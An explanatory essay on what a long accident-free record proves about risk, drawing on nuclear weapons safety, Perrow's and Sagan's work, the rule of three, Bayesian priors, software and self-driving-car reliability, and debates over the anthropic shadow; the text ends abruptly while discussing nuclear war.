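# Does an accident-free safety record show organizational skill or luck?

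## What could explain a long run without a catastrophe?

An accident-free record is a period of operation without one particular catastrophe, though lesser failures may have occurred. Several dangerous technologies have such a record, and nuclear weapons are the best-known case. *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2009) pointed out that no nuclear weapon had detonated by accident in more than sixty years. People who run or defend a hazardous technology tend to rely on such records. John Borrie's *A Limit to Safety*, a paper for the United Nations' disarmament research institute, describes how supporters of nuclear deterrence sometimes cite the absence of detonations in populated areas since 1945 as proof that the risk is very low. Accident researchers have argued since the 1980s over whether such inferences are sound.

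In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan examined the safety record of the organizations that handled nuclear weapons. It looked excellent, good enough to persuade scholars and officials that nuclear arsenals could keep serving as a deterrent. But in formerly classified American archives, he found that the same organizations had a history of close calls that could have ended in a nuclear disaster. Either they handled their weapons well, or they handled them badly and were lucky, or the weapons were less likely to cause a disaster than people feared.

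### Skill, luck and mild hazard

Suppose three drivers have each made 1,000 trips without a serious crash. The first drives carefully on a busy mountain road and has a 1 in 100,000 chance of a serious crash on each trip. The second drives recklessly on the same road and has a 1 in 2,000 chance. The third drives just as recklessly, but on an empty road across a plain, so the chance is again only 1 in 100,000.

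| Driver | Chance of a crash per trip | Chance per trip with a reckless driver at the wheel | Chance of 1,000 clean trips | Explanation of the clean record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful, busy road | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 2,000 | 99% | Skill |
| Reckless, busy road | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 2,000 | 61% | Luck |
| Reckless, empty road | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 99% | Mild hazard |

An organization was skillful if its actions kept the probability of catastrophe low, whether counted per trip, per year or per some other unit. It was lucky if that probability was substantial but no catastrophe occurred. The hazard was mild if catastrophe was improbable however well or badly the organization performed.

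Calling the reckless driver lucky requires knowing only how likely a crash was, given the way he drove. Crediting the careful driver with skill also requires knowing how a worse driver would have fared on the same road, and the careful driver's own trips provide no information about that. So even conclusive proof that the risk was low would not establish whether anyone deserves credit for it.

The word "luck" can also mislead. The reckless driver was lucky in that he ran a 39 percent risk of a serious crash without having one, even though he was more likely than not to finish with a clean record. What counts as a substantial probability also depends on how many trips there are and on what is at stake, so two people can agree on the number and still disagree about whether the record was lucky. Borrie remarks that most people would refuse to board an airliner with even a 1 in 10,000 chance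 of crashing, and then asks what probability could be acceptable for weapons whose use might end civilization.

More than one explanation can also apply to the same record. Suppose the reckless driver reforms a little and halves his risk, to 1 in 4,000 per trip. Over 1,000 trips, his chance of a serious crash falls from 39 percent to 22 percent. The improvement reflects real skill, but a clean record would still owe a good deal to luck. Sagan similarly concluded in his book that the organizations that controlled American nuclear forces in the Cold War had done worse than the public knew but better than anyone should reasonably have expected. He thought there were limits to how safe any organization could be, and he did not consider these organizations incompetent.

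Mild hazard is the easiest of the three explanations to overlook, because both sides in most arguments about safety take the danger for granted. Some of the best evidence for it comes from Charles Perrow, a sociologist otherwise known for his pessimism about dangerous technology. In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide chemical plant in Bhopal, India, killed between 4,000 and 10,000 people. Perrow observed in *Accidents, Normal* that hundreds of plants with the same potential had existed for decades, yet there had been only one Bhopal. The US government counted 17 releases in the United States in 20 years that could have been as bad. Each lacked some other condition for a catastrophe, such as wind blowing toward people or a crowd living nearby in flimsy houses with no warning. Perrow concluded that it is "very hard to have a catastrophe".

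Those 17 releases are no evidence of good management, since the dangerous substance had already escaped. Whether they reflect a mild hazard or luck depends on the chance that the missing ingredients would be present on a given day, which Perrow does not give. If that chance was 1 in 10, a run of 17 harmless releases had only about a one in six chance, and the country was lucky. If it was 1 in 10,000, the run was almost certain and the hazard was mild, at least for that number of releases.

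In 1960, the economist Thomas Schelling made an argument about nuclear war that supports the mild-hazard reading. He argued in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Meteors, Mischief, and War* that decisions, not accidents, cause wars, and that an accident can at most trigger a decision. Leaders who have strong reasons not to start a nuclear war still have those reasons when a radar fails or a bomber crashes. If they hold to those reasons as firmly as Schelling thought, a sloppy warning center adds little to the risk of war. His argument is weaker if leaders would have only minutes to decide and believed that an attack was already under way. It also doesn't apply to the risk that a bomb goes off in a crash, since that can happen without anyone deciding to use it.

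### Exposure, barriers and near misses

All these probabilities are per unit of exposure, which is the number of occasions, or the length of time, in which the catastrophe could have happened. Calendar years are often a poor measure of exposure. In *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* (1981), Perrow forecast about sixteen more serious accidents or near accidents at American reactors within five years. He pointed out that five calendar years meant four hundred years of operation across all the plants running or due to start.

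Whether a safety record looks impressive can depend on the unit used to measure it. The Berkeley researcher Karlene Roberts proposed counting an organization as highly reliable if it could have failed catastrophically tens of thousands of times and did not. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, object that one can imagine a failure in any second of the day, so even an organization with daily fatal accidents would pass. They prefer to compare accident rates for a particular activity over a common operating time. By that measure, they say, aircraft carrier landings, a standard example of high reliability, have a relatively high accident rate.

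There is no agreed unit for measuring exposure to accidental nuclear war. One could count years, false alarms, or days on which forces stood at high alert, and a quiet year surely carries less exposure than a single week of the Cuban missile crisis. The catastrophe must also be defined, because, as Leveson and colleagues put it, comparing likelihoods makes sense only after asking "likelihood of what?" An accidental detonation and an accidental war are different events with different exposures, and a clean record for one is weak evidence about the other.

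A barrier is anything that can stop an ordinary failure from becoming a catastrophe, whether a device, a procedure or a person's judgment. Organizations work on safety mostly by preventing failures and maintaining barriers, so skill would have its effect there. Barriers can also do harm. Dulac and colleagues recount that in 1966 a piece of zirconium that engineers had installed inside the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan as an extra safety feature broke off and blocked the flow of coolant, and part of the core melted.

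A near miss is an event that had a real chance of ending in catastrophe but did not, whatever the reason. (For nuclear weapons, the usual term is close call.) Sometimes a barrier works as designed, and sometimes the only thing that prevents catastrophe is a circumstance no safety manager can take credit for. Perrow describes a vapor cloud over a Florida suburb that could have wiped out the neighborhood, but it formed at night, when no cars were around to ignite it. In 1974 an explosion devastated the Flixborough chemical plant in England on a Saturday, when few workers were in the plant and most of the townspeople were away shopping.

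Whether an event counts as a near miss depends on the catastrophe one has in mind. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979, more than half of the reactor core melted, but the containment building held. That accident was a near miss for someone counting disastrous releases of radiation, but it ended a clean record for someone counting meltdowns.

### Why two schools read one record differently

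Three Mile Island was also the starting point of normal accident theory, the pessimistic school in this field. Perrow argued that parts, procedures and operators will sometimes fail because nothing people build is perfect. In his account, two or more small failures in a complex system can interact in a way that no designer foresaw and no operator understands at the time. If the system is also tightly coupled, meaning that its parts quickly affect one another with little slack between them, the trouble spreads before anyone can work out what is happening. Three Mile Island involved four failures, three of which had occurred before, and operators could easily have handled any of them alone. Adding barriers is no sure remedy, because each one makes the system more complex. Perrow held that such accidents were bound to happen "even in the best of plants", though they might be quite rare.

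High-reliability theory began as a reply to the pessimists. In *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*, Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987) granted that the pessimists had experience and theory behind them, but wrote that a small group of organizations perform hazardous and highly technical tasks every day and almost never fail. They studied air traffic control, an electricity grid and flight operations on US Navy aircraft carriers, and the psychologist Karl Weick soon joined the work. The researchers attributed this reliability to constant training, backups and cross-checks, close attention to small errors, and a readiness to let the people nearest the problem decide. On a carrier's flight deck, even the lowest-ranking sailor has the authority and the duty to halt operations on seeing something wrong.

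Leveson and colleagues note that one can read Sagan's collection of near misses as a story of how close disaster came or of how well defended the system was. A follower of Perrow sees failures interacting in ways nobody planned for and expects that, with enough exposure, some combination will get past the defenses. A follower of La Porte and Roberts sees barriers that held every time. Both have the facts right, but they disagree about how probable catastrophe was in each incident, which nobody can observe directly.

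Neither school can settle the matter by pointing to its own list of cases, because outcomes partly shaped both lists. Leveson and colleagues quote a footnote in which Perrow admitted that he may have judged how complex and tightly coupled some systems were from a rough idea of how often they had accidents. Roberts concedes in *Advancing Organizational Reliability* that most research in her field still starts with organizations that the researchers already believe are reliable, or think should be. Researchers who judge an organization skilled because it has had no accidents cannot then use that skill to explain the absence of accidents. Inspectors can make the same mistake. Perrow reports that federal inspectors declared a Union Carbide plant in West Virginia very safe shortly before a gas release, then returned after the release and found that an accident had been likely.

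The two schools partly agree. Perrow never claimed that management makes no difference. In *Getting to Catastrophe* (2012), he denied that the reactor disasters at Chernobyl and Fukushima were normal accidents, because a normal accident happens even though everyone tries hard to be safe. At Fukushima, he wrote, the operating company had ignored warnings about earthquakes and tsunamis. Dulac and colleagues argue that air traffic control, one of the optimists' chief examples, is safe because its designers deliberately loosened the coupling, by dividing the sky into separate sectors and keeping aircraft far enough apart for controllers to correct their mistakes. Perrow could accept that argument without changing his theory. The two schools still disagree about how much risk is left in a complex, tightly coupled system after good management has done all it can, and whether that risk is small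 enough to ignore over future exposure. A long run without a catastrophe is compatible with either answer, since Perrow too expects these accidents to be rare.

### Past risk and future risk

Whether the risk was low is a separate question from whether it will stay low. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated the 1986 loss of the space shuttle Challenger, found that NASA confused the two. His *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* reported that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100, while management put it at 1 in 100,000. Reviewers often accepted a known risk for the next launch because earlier flights had taken the same risk without failure. Feynman compared this to Russian roulette, where surviving the first shot does little to show that the next is safe.

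Borrie uses a different example, which the writer Nassim Taleb adapted from Bertrand Russell. A turkey is fed every day and grows more confident with each feeding, until it is killed on the Wednesday before Thanksgiving. The gambler's risk was high from the start and he survived by luck, but the turkey really was safe on all those earlier days and went wrong only in assuming that the conditions would last.

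The explanations therefore have different implications for future safety. Skill lasts only as long as the organization keeps up the work that produced it, and a clean record can lead people to relax that work. Feynman found that the criteria for certifying a shuttle's readiness to fly had often grown gradually less strict. A mild hazard stays mild only if the conditions around it don't worsen. Perrow thought they were worsening, as more people lived near risky plants and competition pushed owners to run them hotter and faster. If the record was due to luck, it gives no reason to expect safety in the future.

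In a passage that Borrie quotes, Sagan wrote that people who expect nuclear weapons to remain safe indefinitely should have to prove it, not just point to "a perfect safety record that never really existed". Two decades later, Borrie saw no sign that the burden of proof had shifted. Most nuclear-armed states were still reluctant to publish their recent safety records, so outsiders had little to judge by except the absence of a catastrophe.

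## How much does a run of zero accidents prove?

Even if all we know about a dangerous technology is that it has not yet caused a catastrophe, we can calculate how much that fact is worth as evidence. Let p be the probability of catastrophe in any one year. Suppose for now that p never changes and that the years are independent, so one safe year doesn't affect the risk in the next. The chance of getting through one year without a catastrophe is then 1 − p, and the chance of n clean years in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. At a risk of 10 percent a year, the chance of ten clean years is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 percent. A clean decade would therefore not be very surprising, even with a risk high enough to produce one catastrophe per decade on average.

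### The rule of three

The formula can also be used in reverse, to find how high the risk could be before n clean years became hard to believe. Statisticians usually draw the line at a 5 percent chance, so they solve (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 for p. When p is small, 1 − p is close to e⁻ᵖ (e is about 2.718), so the chance of n clean years is about e⁻ⁿᵖ. Since e⁻³ is about 0.05, np must be about 3, which makes p about 3/n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends this "rule of three" to surgeons who have not yet had a disastrous complication. By that standard, a surgeon with 100 operations and no deaths can rule out only death rates above about 3 percent.

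For nuclear war, 1949 is a sensible year to start counting, because the first Soviet test that year gave a second country the bomb. Starting in 1945 would include Hiroshima and Nagasaki, but *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* (Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, 2018) argues that the Second World War may offer little guidance to the present risk, partly because no other country could retaliate. From 1949 to 2026 is 77 years, so the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3/77, or 3.9 percent a year. Solving the equation exactly gives 3.8 percent. The bound also applies to accidental nuclear war, since an accidental war would have ended the record too.

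People usually attach the phrase "95 percent confidence" to such a figure, and it is easy to misread. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) explains that this kind of confidence measures how severely the record would have tested an unsafe system. If the annual risk were above 3.8 percent, the probability of 77 clean years would be below 5 percent. This does not mean there is a 95 percent probability that the risk is below 3.8 percent. Calculating that probability requires starting with some opinion about the risk.

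### Bounds and estimates

It would be a mistake to treat 3.8 percent as an estimate of the risk. The physicist Adrian Kent (2003) illustrated this mistake in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* with a scare over a particle collider at Brookhaven in New York. Some people feared it might create a "killer strangelet", a hypothetical particle that would set off a runaway reaction and consume the Earth. Physicists answered with a clean record from nature. Cosmic rays cause similar collisions, yet the Moon has survived for 4.5 billion years and stars do not turn into strange matter at any noticeable rate. One group calculated that the risk over the collider's ten-year life was below 2 in 100 million, and added that it would be safe to run the machine for 500 million years.

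Kent replied that such data can only rule out risks above some bound. The true risk might be zero, as current theory implies. It might also equal the bound, in which case 500 million years of operation, or 50 million ten-year runs, would have about a 63 percent chance of destroying the Earth.

Kent tests a bound by asking whether one would go ahead if the true risk were exactly that high. At the bound of 3.8 percent a year, the nuclear risk would be 32 percent over a decade, which hardly anyone would call safe. So the record alone is not reassuring, though the true risk may be far lower. Katzenstein (2025), in *The Missiles of 1962*, cites the forecaster Nate Silver's assumption that large-scale nuclear war has a roughly 0.35 percent chance of happening each year, less than a tenth of the bound. The clean record is compatible with Silver's figure but is not enough to derive it.

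Using the bound as a deliberately cautious estimate can also backfire. In *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (2002), Winkler, Smith and Fryback describe Smith's newborn daughter, Casey, who was the first baby to test positive for a rare metabolic disorder in an experimental screening program, after about 13,000 correct negatives. The rule of three allows a false-positive rate of up to 3 in 13,000, and a doctor who used that figure would give Casey a 1.8 percent chance of having the disorder. An estimate that also drew on expert knowledge of the test gave 5.3 percent, so the cautious assumption about the test had understated her risk.

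### Comparing levels of risk

A likelihood ratio is often more informative than a bound. It measures how much more probable the evidence is under one explanation than under another. The probabilities of 77 years without a nuclear war under each explanation are as follows.

| Annual risk | Chance of 77 clean years | Chance of at least one war in the next 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 99% | 1% |
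| 0.1% | 93% | 10% |
| 0.35% | 76% | 30% |
| 1% | 46% | 63% |
| 3% | 10% | 95% |
| 10% | 0.03% | more than 99.9% |

The 77-year record without war is about 3,000 times as likely if the annual risk was 0.1 percent as if it was 10 percent, which all but rules out the higher figure. It is about ten times as likely at 0.1 percent as at 3 percent, which is respectable evidence for the lower risk. But it is only about twice as likely at 0.1 percent as at 1 percent, and this comparison matters a great deal because those two risks imply very different prospects for the coming century. If the risk was 1 percent a year, war at some point in the 77 years was slightly more likely than not, and the world was lucky to avoid it.

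People can respond correctly to the same evidence and still disagree, because each multiplies the likelihood ratio by the odds they started with. Someone who thought 0.1 percent and 1 percent equally plausible in 1949 should now favor 0.1 percent by two to one. Someone who thought 1 percent was four times as plausible should still favor 1 percent, but only by two to one.

A clean record can't show whether an organization is skilled or faces only a mild hazard. If a careful driver on a busy road and a reckless driver on an empty one have the same risk of an accident per trip, a run of clean trips is equally likely for both. The likelihood ratio between the two explanations is therefore 1, however long the run.

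### The effect of prior beliefs

Calculating a single probability for next year from the record requires a prior, which states how plausible each possible level of risk was before the evidence came in. In the eighteenth century, Pierre-Simon Laplace treated every value of p from 0 to 1 as equally plausible, which statisticians call a uniform prior. He showed that after n clean trials, the chance that the next is also clean is (n + 1)/(n + 2), a formula known as the rule of succession. This is the same as adding two imaginary years to the record, one clean and one with a catastrophe, and taking the proportion of clean years. For nuclear war the result is 78/79, or a risk of about 1.3 percent for the coming year.

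The rule gives a lower chance of avoiding accidents over a longer period. The chance of two more clean years is 78/79 × 79/80, because the second year starts from a record that is one year longer. Each numerator cancels the denominator before it, so the chance of 77 more clean years is 78/155, just over one half. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, found the same pattern for a program that runs continuously. An observer with no previous knowledge who has seen the program run for some period without failing should give it only a 50:50 chance of running that long again without failing.

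But a uniform prior, as Winkler and his co-authors point out, puts half of the probability on risks above 50 percent, which is absurd for most rare events. Other priors are also meant to express ignorance, and they can give very different answers when no events have been observed. The table below compares two ignorance priors with two that express definite opinions. Each has the same effect as adding an imaginary stretch of history to the real record.

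| Imaginary history before 1949 | Annual risk expected in 1949 | Risk for the coming year, after 77 clean years | Chance of 77 more clean years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 war in 2 years (Laplace's uniform prior) | 50% | 1.3% | 50% |
| Half a war in 1 year (Jeffreys prior, a common alternative) | 50% | 0.6% | 71% |
| 1 war in 10 years (a pessimist) | 10% | 1.1% | 53% |
| 1 war in 1,000 years (an optimist) | 0.1% | 0.09% | 93% |

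The pessimist has had to cut the expected risk by almost nine tenths. The optimist has hardly changed it, and the optimist's estimate is still less than a tenth of the pessimist's. A clean record of this length greatly lowers the estimates of people who expected disaster soon, but adds very little for those who already thought disaster unlikely. Anyone who says that the 77 years show the risk to be around 0.1 percent is mostly reporting a prior belief.

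Few people could defend a complete prior. Zhao and colleagues use conservative Bayesian inference, in which the assessor states only what the evidence can support and then takes the worst case among all the priors that fit. Suppose someone is 50 percent confident that the annual risk of nuclear war is at most 0.1 percent and has no other opinion about it. In the worst case, the other half of the probability sits just above 1 percent, where a clean record reduces it least. After 77 clean years, this person can claim 67 percent confidence that the risk is no more than 1 percent, a small increase from 50 percent for that much evidence.

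### How long a record has to be

An annual nuclear war risk of 1 in 10,000 is not an overly strict standard, since it would still add up to about 1 percent per century. By the rule of three, showing with 95 percent confidence that the risk is no higher than that takes 3 divided by 1/10,000, or 30,000 years without a nuclear war. Reaching a likelihood ratio of ten to one in favor of that risk over a risk of 1 in 1,000 would still take about 2,600 years. The actual 77 years give a ratio of only 1.07, which is almost no evidence for the lower risk.

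Engineers ran into this problem when computers began to control aircraft. Civil aviation required fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini note that this requirement was not unreasonable, since a system that just met it would have about a 10 percent chance of failing somewhere in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. But an observer without prior knowledge would have to watch the software run without a catastrophic failure for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years, before giving it even odds of doing so for another billion.

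Strong prior beliefs can lead an assessor to conclude more than the record alone supports, but the conclusion then rests almost entirely on those beliefs. Littlewood and Strigini consider a program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing, and an assessor who wants to conclude that it has a 50 percent chance of lasting a million hours. In one of their examples, the assessor must have believed before the test that the chance was 46 percent.

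Butler and Finelli of NASA reached the same conclusion in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* (1991; journal version 1993). They considered a system that should fail no more than once in a billion ten-hour missions. Testing one copy would take 1.14 million years on average to produce a single failure, and testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years.

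Butler and Finelli also examined the reply that several barriers can make a reliable system out of unreliable parts. Suppose three teams write the same program separately, the computer goes by majority vote, and each version fails once in a million runs. If the failures are independent, two versions will fail together only about 3 times in a trillion runs. But programmers may make the same mistakes. To show that joint failures are that rare, one would have to observe the programs over just as impossible a number of runs. The same objection applies to any organization that multiplies the failure rates of its barriers to conclude that its risk is tiny.

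Two decades later, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) judged in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that their basic message still held, but said they had never proposed one numerical limit for all systems. Faster computers had made far longer simulated tests possible, so the doubt shifted to whether the simulation was faithful and whether the software that checked the answers could be trusted.

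Makers of self-driving cars have since faced the same problem. Zhao and colleagues suggest that they may aim for about one fatal event per 10 billion miles. Demonstrating that rate would take 30 billion miles without a fatality. When Zhao and colleagues wrote in 2020, the self-driving car company Waymo had driven just over 20 million miles on public roads. Even without a fatality, that would have been less than a thousandth of the distance needed.

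### When the risk is not constant

All of these figures assume that the risk is constant and that each year is independent of the others. The first assumption is plainly false for nuclear war. Baum and colleagues stress that the probability of nuclear war rises in crises, when false alarms are more likely and leaders are more likely to believe them.

The bound still holds if each year has its own risk, but it is less useful. The chance of a clean record is then the product of the 77 yearly chances of avoiding war, and the 3.8 percent bound applies to the average risk over the period. We learn almost nothing about any particular year, because a single clean year rules out only risks above 95 percent. If one crisis year carried a 40 percent risk of war and the other 76 carried 0.1 percent each, the chance of a clean record would be 56 percent, which is higher than under a steady risk of 1 percent.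 The record is therefore quite consistent with a history in which war was once nearly as likely as not, and the many quiet years tell us little about the risk in the next crisis.

Failures may also not be independent of one another. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, studied programs whose failures come in clusters, for example because a vehicle enters conditions it can't handle and stays in them for a while. Suppose a program fails on 1 percent of its runs. If the failures are scattered at random, the chance of 300 clean runs is only 5 percent. If they come in bursts of ten, a burst begins only about once in 1,000 runs, and the chance of 300 clean runs rises to nearly 75 percent, which makes a flawless test much weaker evidence that the program is reliable.

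In some of Salako and Zhao's scenarios, a run with no failures justified less confidence than a run with a few, presumably because scattered failures are evidence that failures do not only come in bursts. They also found cases where assuming independence did no harm, so doubt about independence does not automatically discredit a record. The doubt seems serious for nuclear weapons, though, because 77 years are not 77 separate tests of how leaders behave when they believe an attack is under way.

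The system may also change. A repaired program is, strictly speaking, a new program, and Littlewood and Strigini warn that a bad repair can introduce a fault worse than the one it removed. They see no way to rule this out except to run the repaired version for a long time. Since 1949, nuclear forces have changed far more than a repaired program does, in their weapons, their warning systems and the number of countries that have them.

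*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) calculates how much to discount an old record after such a change, using the example of a self-driving car that moves from winter to summer traffic. The assessor in the example has good reason to expect summer to be easier, because difficult situations make up 9 percent of the total in summer and 14 percent in winter, and is 90 percent confident that the car will be at least as safe as before. Even so, 1,000 winter situations without a failure can replace only about 120 summer ones. More winter evidence eventually stops helping, because the remaining doubt is about whether winter resembles summer. The calculation is deliberately cautious, but the change it covers was probably for the better. An old record should count for even less when nobody knows whether the change made things safer or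 more dangerous.

### When a clean record is strong evidence

A clean record is strong evidence when the exposure is very large compared with the risk and the system has stayed much the same. Airliners can come close to this because many copies of one design fly every day. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) compares the roughly 1,000 test flights a new type might make before certification with the more than 62 million flights of the Airbus A320 series. If a type of failure has not occurred in 1,000 flights, its probability could still be as high as 3 in 1,000 per flight. After 62 million flights without one, the upper limit would be about 1 in 20 million. Nuclear reactor operators can likewise combine the operating years of many plants, provided the plants are similar enough.

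The same paper suggests how to get from the small number to the large one without too much risk. Regulators need enough confidence for only the first six months, when few aircraft are in service, and those months then provide evidence for the next six, with a larger fleet. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes similar plans for self-driving cars, in which small early deployments limit the harm while evidence accumulates. Such a plan requires some initial confidence from design and testing, and it works only if society can tolerate a failure along the way. Nuclear deterrence does not have many copies to observe or a small first stage.

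The human species has a much longer clean record than nuclear weapons do. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) used the survival of *Homo sapiens* for at least 200,000 years to set an upper limit on the risk of extinction from natural causes such as asteroids and supervolcanoes. They concluded that the annual risk is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000 and probably below 1 in 87,000. The chance of surviving 200,000 years would be less than one in a million if the annual risk were 1 in 14,000, and about one in ten if it were 1 in 87,000.

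This is strong evidence that the hazard is mild, since for nearly all of that time nobody was doing anything to prevent extinction by asteroid or volcano. It has no bearing on dangers people have created in the past century, because we have been exposed to them so briefly. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues also considered the objection that only survivors can count the years, and judged it unlikely to affect their bounds.

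## Does the record leave out the worst cases?

A species that can study its own past will never find a catastrophe that killed all its members, however dangerous that past was. Several researchers have therefore concluded that survival is poor evidence of low risk. They suspect a selection effect, a distortion that arises because some histories or events never enter the record. A more ordinary selection effect occurs when organizations keep their near misses secret or fail to notice them.

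### Catastrophes that leave no witnesses

Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) argued in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* that we get a false sense of security if we infer from life's nearly 4 billion years on Earth that planet-sterilizing events are extremely rare. Even if such events typically struck each region of space every 10,000 years, anyone alive to think about it would be living in a place that had escaped so far, and would see the same long record that we see.

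Tegmark and Bostrom avoided this problem by using the date of Earth's formation as evidence. If sterilizing events were frequent, few regions of space would stay intact for long, so most observers would live on planets that formed early. Earth formed late, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. From this they calculated, with 95 percent confidence, that such events happen on average at most once every 2.5 billion years. They added that their bounds do not in general cover disasters of human origin, such as nuclear annihilation.

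*Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) extended the worry to disasters that humanity might survive, using a small model from *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (Ćirković, 2007). Suppose an enormous volcanic eruption has a 50% chance of occurring in a given period, and humanity has a 10% chance of surviving it. Of 1,000 planets like ours, about 500 would have an eruption, and people would survive on about 50 of those. Adding the 500 planets without an eruption gives 550 where people can study the past, and only 50 of these, or 1 in 11, have an eruption in their record.

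In symbols, that share is PQ/(1 − P + PQ). The paper divides the true probability, P, by this share to get the "overconfidence parameter", (1 − P + PQ)/Q. Here it is 5.5, so on this account the true probability is 5.5 times what survivors would estimate from their own history. The parameter grows without limit as Q approaches zero. Ćirković and his co-authors concluded that we should have "no confidence" in estimates based on history for events that would certainly extinguish humanity. They called the region of unobservable histories the anthropic shadow.

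They thought the bias would affect poorly understood hazards, such as supervolcanoes and asteroid impacts, that could have wiped out our ancestors and whose frequency we know mainly from traces on Earth. They also rejected the argument that cosmic rays show particle colliders are safe, because if a collision could make the vacuum of space collapse, nobody would be left to notice.

### Is survival itself evidence?

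The arithmetic in this model is correct, but *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (Thomas, 2024) argues that the conclusion doesn't follow. The factor of 5.5 describes what survivors should expect to find in their record if they already know that P is 0.5. Someone studying a real hazard knows the record and has to infer P from it.

Suppose people have lived through 11 periods, one of which had an eruption, and Q is 0.1. They want to know whether the chance of an eruption per period was 1 in 11, as the raw record suggests, or 1 in 2, as the correction would imply.

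| | If the chance was 1 in 2 | If the chance was 1 in 11 | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surviving all 11 periods | 0.14% | 39% | 280 to 1 for the lower chance |
| Finding exactly one eruption, given survival | 39% | 10% | 4 to 1 for the higher chance |
| Both together | 0.05% | 3.9% | 72 to 1 for the lower chance |

The final ratio of 72 to 1 is exactly what we would get by ignoring extinction and treating the eruptions as coin tosses. Anyone who takes survival for granted and looks only at the second row will think that the record understates the danger, because they overlook that survival was far more likely if eruptions were rare, which outweighs the effect in the second row. Thomas compares this mistake to base-rate neglect, as when a doctor interprets a test result without considering how likely the disease was beforehand.

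His argument for treating eruptions like coin tosses has four steps:

1. A man tosses a coin many times and records how often it lands heads. He should become confident that the chance of heads is close to that frequency.
2. Suppose his dog has a known chance of barking at each head, but stays silent throughout. Once he has counted the heads, the silence tells him nothing more about the coin, since the dog's chance of staying silent depends only on how many heads there were.
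3. Jill lives on Mars, safe from eruptions on Earth, and studies Earth's history. An eruption corresponds to a head and a fatal eruption to a bark, so she should reason as the man does. The one new feature is that a fatal eruption changes how many people will ever live.
4. Jack lives on Earth and has the same historical record. Jill could have discovered a fatal eruption and Jack could not, but neither of them did. The only difference in their evidence is that he knows he is Jack and she knows she is Jill, which has no bearing on how often volcanoes erupt. So Jack should agree with Jill.

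Thomas expects the third step to be controversial. We normally match our confidence in an outcome to its known chance, so we are 50 percent confident that a fair coin will land heads. The third step applies this rule to events that affect the number of people. If you knew the general facts about the world but not which person you were, discovering that you were one particular person would be evidence for a world with few people, just as drawing ticket number 7 is evidence for a small lottery over a large one. Your confidence therefore cannot match the chance both before and after the discovery. Thomas keeps the match for people who know who they are, because that is the normal situation, and is not much concerned if it fails in the bizarre situation of not knowing.

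But rejecting the third step does not automatically bring back the anthropic shadow. Philosophers have two main theories of how to reason from one's own existence. Under the self-sampling assumption, you reason as if you were picked at random from all the observers in the actual world. Under the self-indication assumption, you also start out treating worlds with more observers as more probable. *Please Do Anthropics with Actual Math* applies both to a simplified Cold War with either a 99 percent or a 10 percent risk of extinction. Survival is 90 times as likely at the lower risk, and if the two risks seemed equally plausible at first, survivors should favor the lower one by 90 to 1 under both theories.

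Defending the shadow requires a rule that treats being alive at this date as given, so that it provides no information about the risk. Commenters worked out such a rule in an online discussion that Rose (2024) started about Thomas's paper. The rule first picks a date, then picks a world from among those with someone alive on that date. The commenters could think of nobody who had argued for this rule, and noted that Ćirković and colleagues had not. One commenter found that the two standard theories can differ slightly when there is more than one inhabited planet. In his example, survival lowered the probability of the more dangerous hypothesis from 50 percent to 38.5 percent under one theory and 35.7 percent under the other, so it was still evidence of safety under both.

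The main disagreement is over whether our survival counts as evidence, and Thomas has the better argument. He considers a researcher who seeks out ten centenarians on a Mediterranean diet and finds that none has had a fatal heart attack. This is no evidence for the diet, since the researcher picked people who had survived. If the researcher had instead picked ten young people on the diet at random and all of them had reached 100, that would have been excellent evidence. Our case looks more like the second, since nobody searched the universe for a surviving planet and then placed us on it. This may not hold if there are many other inhabited planets and a reason to compare ourselves only with people alive now.

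In *Anthropics made easy?*, Stuart Armstrong reports asking seven people at or around an effective altruism conference whether surviving the Cold War was evidence that it had been less dangerous. It was, but five gave the wrong answer. He thinks they were misled by the true statement that anyone discussing the question must have survived, whether or not the Cold War was safe. That statement is about the probability of survival for people already known to be alive. The question was about the probability that the Cold War was safe, which survival raises.

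If Thomas is right, the calculations for natural hazards need no special correction. The estimate of natural extinction risk based on 200,000 years of human survival stands, even if people needed most of that time to become able to study their past. Tegmark and Bostrom could also have used the age of the universe directly. By Thomas's calculation, 13.7 billion years without a collapse of the vacuum would have limited the rate to at most once in 4.5 billion years, a stronger bound than theirs.

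### Nuclear wars and reactor accidents leave survivors

Even if the anthropic shadow is real, it should be weak for nuclear war, because by most estimates many people would survive and know that the war had happened. *Anthropic Arguments and MAD* (2013) describes a popular argument that we could only have observed a Cold War without a nuclear war, because a nuclear war would have left no observers.

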